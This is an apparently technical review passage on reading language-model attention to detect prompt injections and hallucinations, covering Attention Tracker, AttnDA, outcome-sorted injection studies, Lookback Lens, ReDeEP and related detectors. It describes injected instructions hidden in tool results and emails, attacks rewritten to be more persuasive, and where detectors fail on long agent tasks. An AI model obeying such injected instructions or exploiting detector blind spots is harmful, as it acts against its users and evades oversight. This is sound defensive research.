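### How Attention Tracker works

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) looked at where the last position of a prompt attends when the data contains an injected instruction. In certain heads, attention moved from the original instruction to the injected one. They called this the distraction effect and built a detector based on it.

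The detector first needs a set of heads that show the effect clearly. Hung and colleagues gave each model a trivial instruction, to say a random word, followed by one of 30 random sentences that GPT-4 had written. They then ran the same prompts with a simple injected request added to each sentence. For each head, let $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ be the mean and standard deviation of its attention mass on the instruction in the normal prompts, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ the same for the attacked prompts. The detector keeps the head if

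$$\mu_N-4\sigma_N>\mu_A+4\sigma_A$$

Suppose a head's mean falls from 0.60 to 0.40 under attack. If both standard deviations are 0.02, the first mean minus four standard deviations is 0.52 and the second mean plus four is 0.48, so the head passes. If they are 0.03, the two values are 0.48 and 0.52, and the head fails. In Llama-3-8B, only three of 1,024 heads (about 0.3%) passed. On one test collection, those three heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads together. Using five standard deviations instead of four left about one head and lowered the AUROC to 0.869.

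To check a new prompt, the detector averages the attention mass on the instruction $I$ over the set $H$ of selected heads:

$$F=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}A_h(I)$$

This is the focus score. If it falls below a chosen threshold, the application rejects the prompt. The check needs no extra run of the model, because the attention weights come from the run that would have produced the answer anyway.

The formula above is the published one, but the released code, which Kawasaki and Lee followed, uses the instruction share instead of the attention mass. The mass can change while the share stays the same. In the invented head from earlier, the instruction had a mass of 0.06 and a share of 0.20. If the first token's weight rose from 0.55 to 0.775 and every other weight halved, the mass would fall to 0.03 but the share would stay at 0.20. A threshold chosen for one version therefore can't be reused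 for the other.

On two collections of short prompts, Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 in all five models tested. Hung and colleagues also found that the attack strategies with the highest success rates left the least total attention on the original instruction. This is some evidence linking attention to obedience, but they compared a handful of strategies, not individual responses. The strategies also add different amounts of text to the data, and added text can lower attention on the instruction whether or not the model obeys.

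### From short prompts to agent tasks

Hung and colleagues lengthened the data in Llama-3 prompts and saw the focus score fall only slowly, so they concluded that length has little effect on it. But *AttnTrace* (2025), which introduces a method for tracing an output back to parts of its context, reports that the best threshold for Attention Tracker changes with context length, as dilution would predict. Attention Tracker also ran out of GPU memory on long contexts, so the *AttnTrace* experiments split them into 2,000-word chunks and used the lowest score of any chunk.

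Kawasaki and Lee tested the detector on AI agents, which read long tool results while carrying out a user's task. They counted the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the document. With heads selected using the synthetic sentences, the mean AUROC over five models was 0.97 on short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo's agent tasks, where it ranged from 0.39 for Qwen2-1.5B to 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B. In Llama-3-8B, the scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo prompts largely overlapped.

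Dilution is probably part of the problem, since differences in prompt length can hide an injection's effect. Another part is the 41.7% of heads in Qwen2-1.5B whose instruction share rose under attack. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all of these, because it keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls.

Kawasaki and Lee therefore built AttnDA, a linear classifier that uses every head and lets the weights be positive or negative. With $R_h$ for the instruction share in head $h$, and the means and variances now taken over these shares, its score is

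$$g=\sum_h w_hR_h,\qquad w_h=\frac{\mu_{A,h}-\mu_{N,h}}{(1-\varepsilon)(\sigma_{A,h}^2+\sigma_{N,h}^2)+\varepsilon}$$

A head gets a large weight if its share changes a lot under attack and otherwise varies little. The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps heads with a tiny variance from dominating. Suppose an attack lowers the share in one head from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises it in another from 0.3 to 0.5. The average is 0.45 both before and during the attack, so it can't be used to detect the attack. If every variance is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, AttnDA gives the heads weights of −10 and 10, and the score rises from −3 to 1.

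The table shows mean AUROC over the five models. "Synthetic" detectors were trained on the random sentences, and "matched" detectors were trained on other prompts from the same collection as the test prompts.

| Test prompts | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, matched | AttnDA, synthetic | AttnDA, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
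| Emails (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Tool results (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Agent tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

AttnDA's score of 0.94 on AgentDojo suggests that attention in agent tasks carries information about injections, but not in the form that Attention Tracker assumes. The score is uncertain because training and testing had to share the 51 AgentDojo samples. Its 95% interval is 0.84 to 1.00, which doesn't include the uncertainty from having so little training data.

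AttnDA also transferred poorly to AgentDojo, scoring only 0.62 to 0.65 after training on any of the other three collections. Kawasaki and Lee compared the learned weights in Qwen2-1.5B and found that those from AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.17 with those from other data. Two random resamples of the AgentDojo training data gave weights with a similarity of 0.80. Different attention heads seem to respond to an injection in a long tool result than to one in a short text.

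None of these figures measures whether the model obeyed the injection. Kawasaki and Lee labeled a prompt as an attack if it contained an injection, even if the model read the injection and ignored it. If the model's attention then stayed on the user's task, this would count as a miss for the detector, although the attention would have matched the behavior. The 0.57 on AgentDojo shows that the detector performs poorly there, but not whether attention tracks what the model does.

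### Attacks that worked and attacks that failed

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, sorted injections by outcome. They gave two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, 2,000 attacks each and 1,000 harmless prompts as controls. A language model judged each response twice, and a further pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the response carried out the injected instruction. Quoting, translating or refusing the instruction did not count. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

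They selected heads with Hung and colleagues' synthetic procedure, which gave 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma, and scored each prompt by one minus the average instruction share. The outcomes played no part in choosing the heads. They then calculated the AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks, using the same controls, and did the same for four other methods that read a model's internal state:

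| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker did best on successful attacks in both models and much worse on failed ones. In Qwen's selected heads, the user's task received on average 53% of the attention on the task and document combined when the attack failed, and 19% when it succeeded. In Gemma, the shares were 48% and 23%. These shares are converted from Attention Tracker's mean scores.

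PIShield shows the opposite pattern, doing better on failed attacks than on successful ones. It is a linear classifier trained on the model's internal state at the last position of prompts with and without injections. J-Lens, which translates internal states into words and is used here to find concepts related to attacks, also did better on failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model which clearly registers an injection as suspicious is more likely to reject it, so strong signs of recognition can accompany a failed attack. Low attention to the user's task would instead suggest that the injected text is shaping the response.

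The exposure probe doesn't fit that explanation well. It was also trained to detect whether an agent had encountered an injection, not whether the agent obeyed, yet it did better on successful attacks in both models. Recognising an injection doesn't reliably protect a model. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Jianshuo Dong and colleagues that examined 634 turns in which a probe detected that Qwen3-8B had read an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took an action that didn't defend against it.

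Each AUROC compares attacks with harmless prompts, so none directly measures how well successful attacks can be told from failed ones. The BASIS study by Qin and colleagues did make that comparison, using trained probes. A probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly, but its score had an AUROC of only 0.707 for telling which attacks worked. A probe trained on the outcomes reached 0.953. So a model's state before it starts to answer can contain a good deal of information about whether it will obey an injected instruction, and a detector trained only to detect injections may miss much of it.

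Gupta and Tembey added text to failed attacks to make them more persuasive, then replaced the originals with the versions that worked. These replacements make up 53 of the successful attacks on Qwen and 234 (41%) of those on Gemma. The added text might draw attention away from the user's task whether or not the model obeys the attack.

But it can't explain the whole gap. This kind of AUROC is the average, over attacks, of the fraction of controls that each attack outscores. In the worst case, all 234 adapted attacks on Gemma outscored every control, and the 234 failed attacks they replaced would have done so too. The other 335 successful attacks would then have an AUROC of 0.81, and putting the replaced attacks back would raise the AUROC for failed attacks only from 0.64 to 0.69. For Qwen, the same assumptions give 0.95 for the other successful attacks and 0.70 for the failed ones.

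Differences between the attacks themselves are harder to rule out. The successful attacks may have been longer, worded differently or of another type, and Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect this. A longer injection dilutes the instruction share and might also be more persuasive. A better test would compare pairs of injections that have the same length and nearly the same wording, where the model obeys only one of the two.

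Every prompt also used the same template, which stated the task and then introduced the external content under a heading. Attacks and controls shared this template, so the format didn't distinguish them. But the template marks the boundary between instruction and document more clearly than many agent prompts do, and Kawasaki and Lee's results on AgentDojo are a reason to doubt that the same 19 or 12 heads would work there.

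In many of the prompts, the user's task was to summarise the document or extract facts from it, so the model had to read the document even when it ignored the injection. The low instruction share in successful attacks therefore probably reflects more than the model reading the document. Gupta and Tembey did not change the attention, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the shift in attention caused the model to obey. The model could also have taken up the injected instruction at earlier positions, which then affected the attention at the last position.

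### Ordinary instructions

Without an attacker, attention to an instruction is less closely linked to whether the model follows it, and studies disagree even about the direction of the link. Silva and colleagues' Influence measure predicted fairly well whether a model would summarise in French. But of three later studies of ordinary constraints, one found less attention to the constraint when the model failed to follow it, one found more, and one found no clear difference.

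The finding of no difference comes from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026). Rana told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use a particular word, then gave it a prompt whose natural answer was that word. For example, the model had to complete "The capital of France is" without using "Paris". The model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word for 624 of 2,500 such prompts.

Rana measured attention from the last position, averaged over heads and layers. The forbidden word, as mentioned in the instruction, received more attention than the words "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so this pattern doesn't explain the failures. An earlier version of the paper had not reported how often its signs of failure also appeared in successes. Without that comparison, the model might seem to fail because it attends to the word and overlooks the prohibition.

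The actual weights were almost the same too. Among prompts where the model strongly preferred the forbidden word without the instruction, that word received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, while "Do not" received 0.6% in both. But the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in successes and only 0.19 in failures. Some of this difference follows from the definition of failure, because a word that the model writes must have kept a fairly high probability.

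The larger differences between failures and successes arose after the model had attended to the instruction. In the last layer, the feedforward part added 12.4 points to the forbidden word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Attention weights can therefore be the same in both groups even when the model processes the attended information differently.

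Rana's averages over all heads may still hide a difference confined to a few of them. Attention Tracker, for example, worked best with 0.3% of the heads in Llama-3. The measure also covers only attention from the last position, so it misses any information that relay tokens pass on. Rana says that testing the causal role of attention would require knockout experiments, which the study did not include.

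Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that attention to a prompt's constraints was lower when models failed to meet them. When they asked models to reason step by step before answering prompts with simple constraints, such as a minimum number of words, compliance fell in 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B, for example, satisfied 59.0% of the constraints, down from 75.2%. They then measured the average attention per constraint token while a model wrote its answer, with and without the reasoning.

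Attention to the constraints was usually lower after reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell further on average when reasoning had hurt compliance than when it had helped, particularly in the early and middle layers. Some fall is expected because reasoning adds text to the context, which dilutes attention. This dilution may do little harm, since Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and compliance. The extra fall when reasoning hurt compliance is more interesting, but they didn't test whether raising attention again would have restored compliance.

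Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They took problems that a model had solved and added five constraints that its correct solution already met, such as having a certain length or containing a certain word. Models then failed some of the same problems. In mathematics, the 21 models still solved between 65.3% and 97.8% of the problems they had solved before.

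Qi and colleagues measure how much a model attends to the constraints by finding the smallest set of tokens that together receive half of a head's attention, then dividing the fraction of constraint tokens in that set by the fraction in the whole context. If constraints make up 20 of 200 tokens in the context and one of the five tokens in the set, the score is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. In seven models, the average score over heads in the last four layers was higher for failed answers than for successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end of the response.

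"Failed" here means that the model got the problem wrong, not that it broke a constraint. In a related test with required keywords, models satisfied more than 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. In many of the failures, the model may therefore have obeyed the constraint at the expense of the task. If so, high attention to the constraints would be consistent with following them.

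The score may also depend on the length of the response. As a response grows, the constraints become a smaller fraction of the context, so the score rises even if the constraints keep the same place among the most-attended tokens. If wrong answers tend to be longer, they would score higher towards the end for that reason alone.

These studies use different models, layers, formulas and definitions of failure, so their results don't strictly contradict one another. But they make it hard to name a level of attention that amounts to following an instruction, partly because the level needed depends on what competes with the instruction. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a failure as a step at which competing rules from the rest of the prompt and the text written so far outweigh an instruction that applies.

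In Rana's prompts, the instruction often competes mainly with the model's parametric memory, which receives no attention weight. The model's preference for "Paris" comes from this memory. When the model gave the forbidden word a probability below 0.2 without the instruction, 5% of the answers sampled with the instruction still contained the word. When that probability was 0.8 or more, 44% did. An instruction share compares the instruction only with the documents, so it doesn't measure this kind of competition.

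Raising attention still helps in many cases. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) monitors attention to an instruction and increases it only when it is too low. This improved instruction following on four tasks in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. As with GUIDE, the improvement doesn't show that too little attention caused the original failures.

Masking an instruction tests whether the model uses it more directly than measuring attention does. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* treats its attention profiles as descriptive and uses masking to test whether the model uses its prompt. Masking the 20 learned vectors lowered the model's accuracy to what it had been without them, although they received little attention in the final layer. Masking the automatically optimized instruction lowered accuracy to slightly below what the model achieved with the simpler instruction the optimizer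 had started from.

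## Does attention to documents show that the answer came from them?

Masking a document is less informative than masking an instruction, because the model may have learned the document's content in training. Suppose the document contained the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is painted orange" and the question was about that bridge. A model could copy "orange" from the document or recall it from training, and in either case it would probably still answer "orange" with the document masked. The bridge at Arlen is invented, so no model can have learned its colour, though a model could still guess green from what it learned about other bridges.

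High attention to documents is compatible with at least three cases. The model may copy the answer from the right passage, read that passage but answer from parametric memory, or take the answer from the wrong passage, such as one about another bridge. The last position can put the same attention mass on the documents in all three cases, so the instruction share can't be used to distinguish them.

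### Changing the fact

The decisive check is to change the fact in the document and see whether the answer changes. In the Arlen prompt, the experimenter replaces "green" with "red" and changes nothing else. If "vert" becomes "rouge", the answer depends on that word. If the model still writes "vert", the colour came from somewhere else. Changing one passage at a time also shows when the model has used the wrong passage.

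Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, applied this test to ATLAS, a question-answering model trained together with its own search program. They compare the two candidate answers with a log ratio:

$$Y=\ln\frac{P(\text{altered answer})}{P(\text{original answer})}$$

The document's effect is the rise in $Y$ when the altered version replaces the original. Suppose the original document gives "vert" a probability of 0.9 and "rouge" 0.0009, and the altered one gives "vert" 0.02 and "rouge" 0.88. Then $Y$ rises from −6.9 to 3.8, an effect of 10.7 nats. If the altered document left "vert" at 0.9 and raised "rouge" only to 0.001, the effect would be 0.1 nats, however much attention the document received.

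Farahani and Johansson kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a document, so parametric memory could always compete. ATLAS still showed a strong tendency to copy the altered fact. The wording of the document made a large difference, though, as their example "What is the capital of Sweden?" shows:

| Content of the document | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm became Sweden's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
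| Milan became Sweden's capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan became Italy's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |
| Milan has been "the capital" since 1634, no country named | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Milan became well known in Sweden | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan became well known, no country named | Stockholm | 0.67 |

The fifth document doesn't call Milan a capital, yet ATLAS answered "Milan" with more confidence than when the document stated outright that Milan was the capital. The answer came from the document even though the document doesn't support it. Most of the detectors described below learn from labels that record whether a document supports an answer, not whether the answer came from it.

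In this example, naming Sweden seems to matter more than mentioning a capital. On average, though, the subject and the relation mattered about equally. When Farahani and Johansson added noise to the embeddings of the words for either one, ATLAS relied less on the document, by similar amounts.

A changed answer is stronger evidence than an unchanged one, because altering a fact creates a conflict that the original prompt didn't have. A model that copied "Stockholm" from the true version might fall back on memory when the altered version has Milan, because Milan is implausible. Removing the document as well therefore helps. If a model answers "orange" for the Golden Gate Bridge without a document but "bleu" when the document gives the color as blue, it could have answered from memory, but its answer follows the document when there is one. ATLAS was also trained to use retrieved passages, and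 Farahani and Johansson leave open whether models without such training behave the same way.

### Remembering through the document

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, used attention blocking to compare memory and documents in LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2. Their prompts were unfinished statements such as "Eavan Boland was born in", where the answer is Dublin. For the document condition, GPT-4 wrote five short segments of text about each fact, only one of which contained the answer. The table shows how far the answer's probability fell when the last position could not attend to certain words:

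| Words blocked | LLaMA-2 | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's name, no document | 95% | about 60% |
| Subject's name in the question, with a document | under 5% | under 5% |
| Answer in the document | 20% | 25% |

(A shorter paper by the same team, Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gives 20% and 25% as the drops without a document. Those are the figures for the answer word in the longer paper, so one of the two papers has probably mislabelled them.)

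Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the models take a shortcut, relying on the document and hardly using parametric memory. The first two rows do show that the name in the question matters much less once there is a document. But the answer kept at least three quarters of its probability when the answer word was blocked, so most of that probability didn't depend on the direct link. "Dublin" may have reached the output through other tokens, or it may have come from parametric memory. The document agreed with the models' parametric memory, so this experiment can't distinguish these two explanations.

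Two features of the prompts also favoured the document. They instructed the model to use the context "and not prior knowledge", so a low reliance on memory may partly reflect that instruction. The document also named the subject, Eavan Boland, which gave the model a second mention of her from which to retrieve its stored knowledge.

Wadhwa and colleagues also corrupted parts of the prompt and restored the feedforward output at the subject's name. In LLaMA-2, restoring it recovered 0.2 of the answer's probability without a document and only 0.0375 with one. However, they corrupted only the name when there was no document, and both the name and the whole document when there was one. Restoring the name should help less when the document is still corrupted.

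The size of the vectors that attention copies predicted these effects poorly. In LLaMA-2 with a document, the average size was 7.1 for the answer word and 5.6 for the subject's name in the question, a ratio of 1.3, but blocking the answer word had at least four times the effect of blocking the name.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, showed that a model can use a document's words to recall a fact it already knows. They gave GPT-2 XL a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital. The model had answered all of these questions correctly without the statement. When it still answered "Paris", blocking the last position's attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, but blocking its attention to "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less likely.

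The last position was evidently getting the remembered capital from the document's mention of France. Jin and colleagues propose that early feedforward layers add stored facts about a country to the vector at its name, and later attention heads extract the capital from that vector. In such cases, attention to the document helps produce an answer that contradicts it. Weighting attention by value vectors doesn't fix this, because the remembered fact is in the value vector of a document token.

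Jin and colleagues found that memory heads, in the middle and later layers, extracted the remembered capital, while separate context heads extracted the one in the statement. On questions about capital cities, averaged over eight models, setting the context heads' outputs to zero raised the rate of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and doing the same to the memory heads raised the rate of answers from the document from 50.3% to 88.8%. Prompting was a less reliable way to control which source a model used. A prompt telling GPT-2 XL to use its memory lowered its rate of memory answers about capitals from 59.2% to 12.5%.

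Attention on a document may therefore be more informative when measured separately for each type of head. But identifying the memory and context heads required altered facts, and the heads don't work equally well for every kind of fact. Intervening on the heads found with capital cities raised the share of GPT-2 XL's answers about countries that came from memory only from 37.2% to 50.9%.

A model can also use its memory and a document together. When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. The blocking results suggest that it copied the capital from the true statement instead of extracting it from the country's name. Memory seems to have helped the model select the true statement, and the document supplied the word, so the answer can't be attributed to just one of them.

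### The lookback ratio

In practice, engineers often want to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that the documents contradict or don't support, without rerunning the model on altered documents. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tried to do this from attention weights alone. Their lookback ratio compares attention to the prompt with attention to the text the model has written so far. With $C$ for the prompt tokens, $G$ for the generated tokens and $\bar a$ for per-token attention, the ratio for one head is

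$$LR=\frac{\bar a(C)}{\bar a(C)+\bar a(G)}$$

Suppose a head puts 0.75 of its attention on a prompt of 300 tokens and 0.25 on 20 generated tokens. The averages per token are 0.0025 and 0.0125, so the ratio is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0125), or 0.17, although the prompt gets three quarters of the attention. The ratio can't be computed for "vert", the first token of the answer, because there is no generated text to compare with. The measure suits summaries and longer answers.

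The ratio also can't separate instructions from documents, because everything in the prompt counts towards $C$, including the instruction, the question, the chat template and the attention sink. A head that attends only to "French" in the prompt can have the same ratio as one that attends only to "green".

Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied passages. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated parts of each response and judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct. In a check of 70 summaries, its judgments agreed with people's 97% of the time. The detector, Lookback Lens, is a logistic regression on the ratios of all 1,024 attention heads, averaged over the span of text being tested.

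The table shows AUROC for detectors trained on the answers to questions. The rival detector uses the model's internal vectors at layer 28. In the easier test, GPT-4o's annotations defined where each stretch began and ended. In the harder one, the detector classified every window of eight tokens.

| Detector | Marked stretches, questions | Marked stretches, summaries | Windows, questions | Windows, summaries |
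|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Internal vectors | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

Lookback Lens matched the richer detector on marked stretches of text. On windows of text, it did worse than the richer detector on the task it was trained on and better on the new task, though neither did well on the new one. Attention ratios thus carry a good deal of information about whether a statement has support, and this information depends somewhat less on the task than what the richer detector uses.

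These results don't show that more attention to the prompt means a better-supported answer. Many heads had negative coefficients, so a higher ratio in those heads counted towards predicting a hallucination. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that such heads keep the response consistent with itself and so need to attend to the generated text. A negative coefficient can also arise when a head corrects for others that behave similarly. The 100 heads with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, scored 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the 100 most positive and 0.74 for the 100 most negative.

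Lookback Lens can also improve a model's output. The model writes eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, and the detector keeps the one it scores as best supported. This raised the share of correct summaries on a second news collection from 49.0% to 58.6%, so the score is useful on new text. But the method selects among continuations without changing the model's attention, so the gain isn't evidence that attending to the document made the summaries correct.

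The labels limit what the detector can show about where a statement came from. If a model writes that the Golden Gate Bridge is orange and the document agrees, GPT-4o marks the statement as correct, whether the model copied the fact or remembered it from training. The labels therefore don't train the detector to distinguish copying from remembering.

### New models and the lookback ratio

In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors work on models they weren't trained on. They trained each detector on responses from five models and tested it on a sixth, leaving out each model in turn. The models answered questions, wrote summaries and turned structured data into text, all from supplied material.

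The lookback features scored an average AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing, because a head's index has no meaning outside its own model. Shuffling the heads within a layer, along with their parts of the output matrix, doesn't change the function the model computes. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but on one hallucinated token, the correlation between their lookback values at matching head positions was only 0.04. The value for head 13 in layer 30 was near its maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral.

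Chuang and colleagues moved their detector from the 7B to the 13B version of LLaMA-2 by fitting a map between the two models' attention heads. On questions, the transferred detector's AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.93 for a detector trained on the 13B model. Matching the heads helped much less between less closely related models (third row below).

LEMON, the new detector, treats tokens as points in a graph and attention weights as the links between them. Its design gives the same result however the heads within a layer are ordered. It also uses the probability of each generated token. These are the averages over the six models, with a range where there are two versions:

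| Detector | AUROC on an unseen model |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios, heads matched | 0.571 |
| Token probabilities, simple detector | 0.598 |
| LEMON with token probabilities only | 0.645 |
| LEMON with attention only | 0.646–0.656 |
| LEMON with both | 0.678–0.694 |

So attention carries a signal that transfers between models, but adding it to the token probabilities raised the AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.05.

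Another of the group's tests suggests that this signal isn't specific to documents. They applied the trained detectors to ten sets of answers to general-knowledge questions, which the models had answered without a document, using only what they had learned in training. LEMON averaged 0.67 to 0.68 there, about the same as before. A detector that works about as well without documents can't be measuring only how much a model used them. It may be detecting something more general, such as the model's uncertainty.

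### Scoring memory and documents separately

Lookback Lens has no term for parametric memory. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, added one. Their external context score takes the 10% of retrieved tokens that a head attends to most, averages the final-layer vectors at those tokens, and compares the result with the vector at the current position:

$$E=\cos\!\left(x_n,\;\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}x_j\right)$$

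Here $T$ is the set of selected tokens and $x$ is the final-layer vectors. To compute the parametric knowledge score, ReDeEP converts the residual stream into word probabilities before and after a feedforward layer and measures how much they change. ReDeEP predicts a hallucination when late feedforward layers change the prediction a lot and certain heads have low context scores.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. On RAGTruth, a collection of hand-labelled responses, ReDeEP's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.82 across three Llama models, 0.02 to 0.04 above the best competing method for each model. On a second collection, the lead was 0.03 to 0.12.

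Sun and colleagues found that the hallucinations sometimes occurred because the heads missed the relevant text, but more often the heads attended to it and the model lost the information later. If that's right, a measure of attention to the document would look normal in most of these failures.

Both scores are imperfect measures of where an answer came from. An answer the model recalls from memory can get a high context score if it closely resembles the document. Translating a fact from the document would count as parametric knowledge, because a feedforward layer that turns "green" into "vert" changes the word probabilities a great deal.

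*InterpDetect* (2025), a later detector, calculates the scores for chunks of text instead of single tokens, to save time and take in more context. *FACTUM* (2026), another detector, argues that the context score covers the whole prompt, so instructions and the user's question dilute the signal from the documents. The published formula covers only the retrieved text, so this criticism would apply only to an implementation that departs from it.

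Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, raise a more basic problem, which is that Sun and colleagues tested whether the scores predict hallucinations but not whether they measure the use of documents or memory. Their own measure of document use is closer to an experiment. They keep the question and the answer so far, replace the retrieved documents with random ones, and compare the two next-token distributions, $P$ and $Q$. With the similarity function they chose, the score simplifies to

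$$\tfrac12\left\lVert \sum_v P(v)\,e_v-\sum_v Q(v)\,e_v\right\rVert^2$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, scaled to length 1. If the retrieved document makes the model certain of "vert" and a random one makes it certain of "rouge", the score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two words. Colour words probably have similar embeddings. With a similarity of 0.6, a complete change of answer would score only 0.4, less than a switch to an unrelated word.

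Yeh and colleagues confirmed in all four models that the score was higher with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. These are sensible minimum checks, but with more than 65,000 tokens, even a slight difference would pass them. The full detector also measures how late in the network the prediction settles, as a sign of memory use. It beat earlier detectors of this type by up to 13 AUROC points on one benchmark.

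Replacing a document with a random one can miss copying that altering a fact would reveal. If the original document says the Golden Gate Bridge is orange, a model given a random document would still produce "orange" from its training, so the score would be near zero even if the model had copied the word from the original. Changing "orange" to "blue" in the original document would reveal the copying.

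### One right document among thousands

The third case, reading the wrong passage, becomes more likely as documents accumulate. Gollapudi and colleagues, whose small model has to name the document that answers a query, split the attention output of layer 19 into the part copied from the correct document and the part copied from everything else. These are the median lengths of the vectors, with the model's accuracy on the same collection:

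| Documents in the prompt | From the correct document | From everything else | Whole output | Correct document relative to whole | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 43.0 | 17.5 | 47.5 | 0.91 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.0 | 21.1 | 45.4 | 0.74 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 7.6 | 33.6 | 43.0 | 0.19 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 34.6 | 36.9 | 0.06 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 29.9 | 30.3 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The two parts don't add up to the whole because the vectors point in different directions. The whole output shrank by only 36%, while the correct document's part almost vanished, so what the layer still added to the residual stream came from the wrong text. Attention mass summed over all documents would not show this change, because it doesn't distinguish the correct document from the others.

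Some heads could still find the correct document after the model as a whole had begun to fail. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19 ranked it first for 33% of queries, while the model named it for only 18.8%. With 10,000 documents, the share for the heads fell to 8%. Because of dilution, a head can also rank a document first and still give it little weight, and it isn't obvious in advance which of the 16 heads to trust.

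Changing the attention restored much of the accuracy, which is good evidence that diluted attention was a cause of the failure. When Gollapudi and colleagues limited the later layers to the 256 highest-scoring documents, accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 19%, compared with 20.2% for a conventional search model of the same size. They also trained a version whose attention scores grow with the logarithm of the number of documents. It reached about 17%, although the correct document still received only 1.9% of layer 19's attention. The failure isn't limited to small models, since the accuracy of Gemini-3-flash, a large commercial model, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% between 500 and 10,000 documents. Gemini's attention weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't check whether its attention was diluted too.

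*AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) compared prompts containing the 20 best search results for a question, results 41 to 60, results 81 to 100, and 20 random passages. The less relevant the passages were, the more attention went from the question's tokens to the first token of the context. An attention sink should behave this way if it takes up attention that isn't needed elsewhere. High attention to the first token could therefore serve as a warning that the documents contain no answer.

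Low attention to the documents would be an unreliable warning that none is relevant, because some documents received high attention even when all were irrelevant. Luo and colleagues therefore trained an extra attention layer to attend to relevant documents if there were any, and otherwise to the instruction at the start of the prompt. In that layer, a high share of attention on the instruction means that the search found no relevant documents, but it doesn't measure whether the model follows the instruction.

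They use one minus this attention to the instruction as a confidence score for the answer. On questions that require combining several passages, answers with a score below 0.1 had an average F1 of 0.13, and those with a score above 0.9 averaged 0.91. Across individual answers, the correlation between score and F1 was only 0.35. The score depends only on the question and the passages and is set before the model starts to answer, so it would be the same whether the model then copied "orange" from a passage or remembered it.
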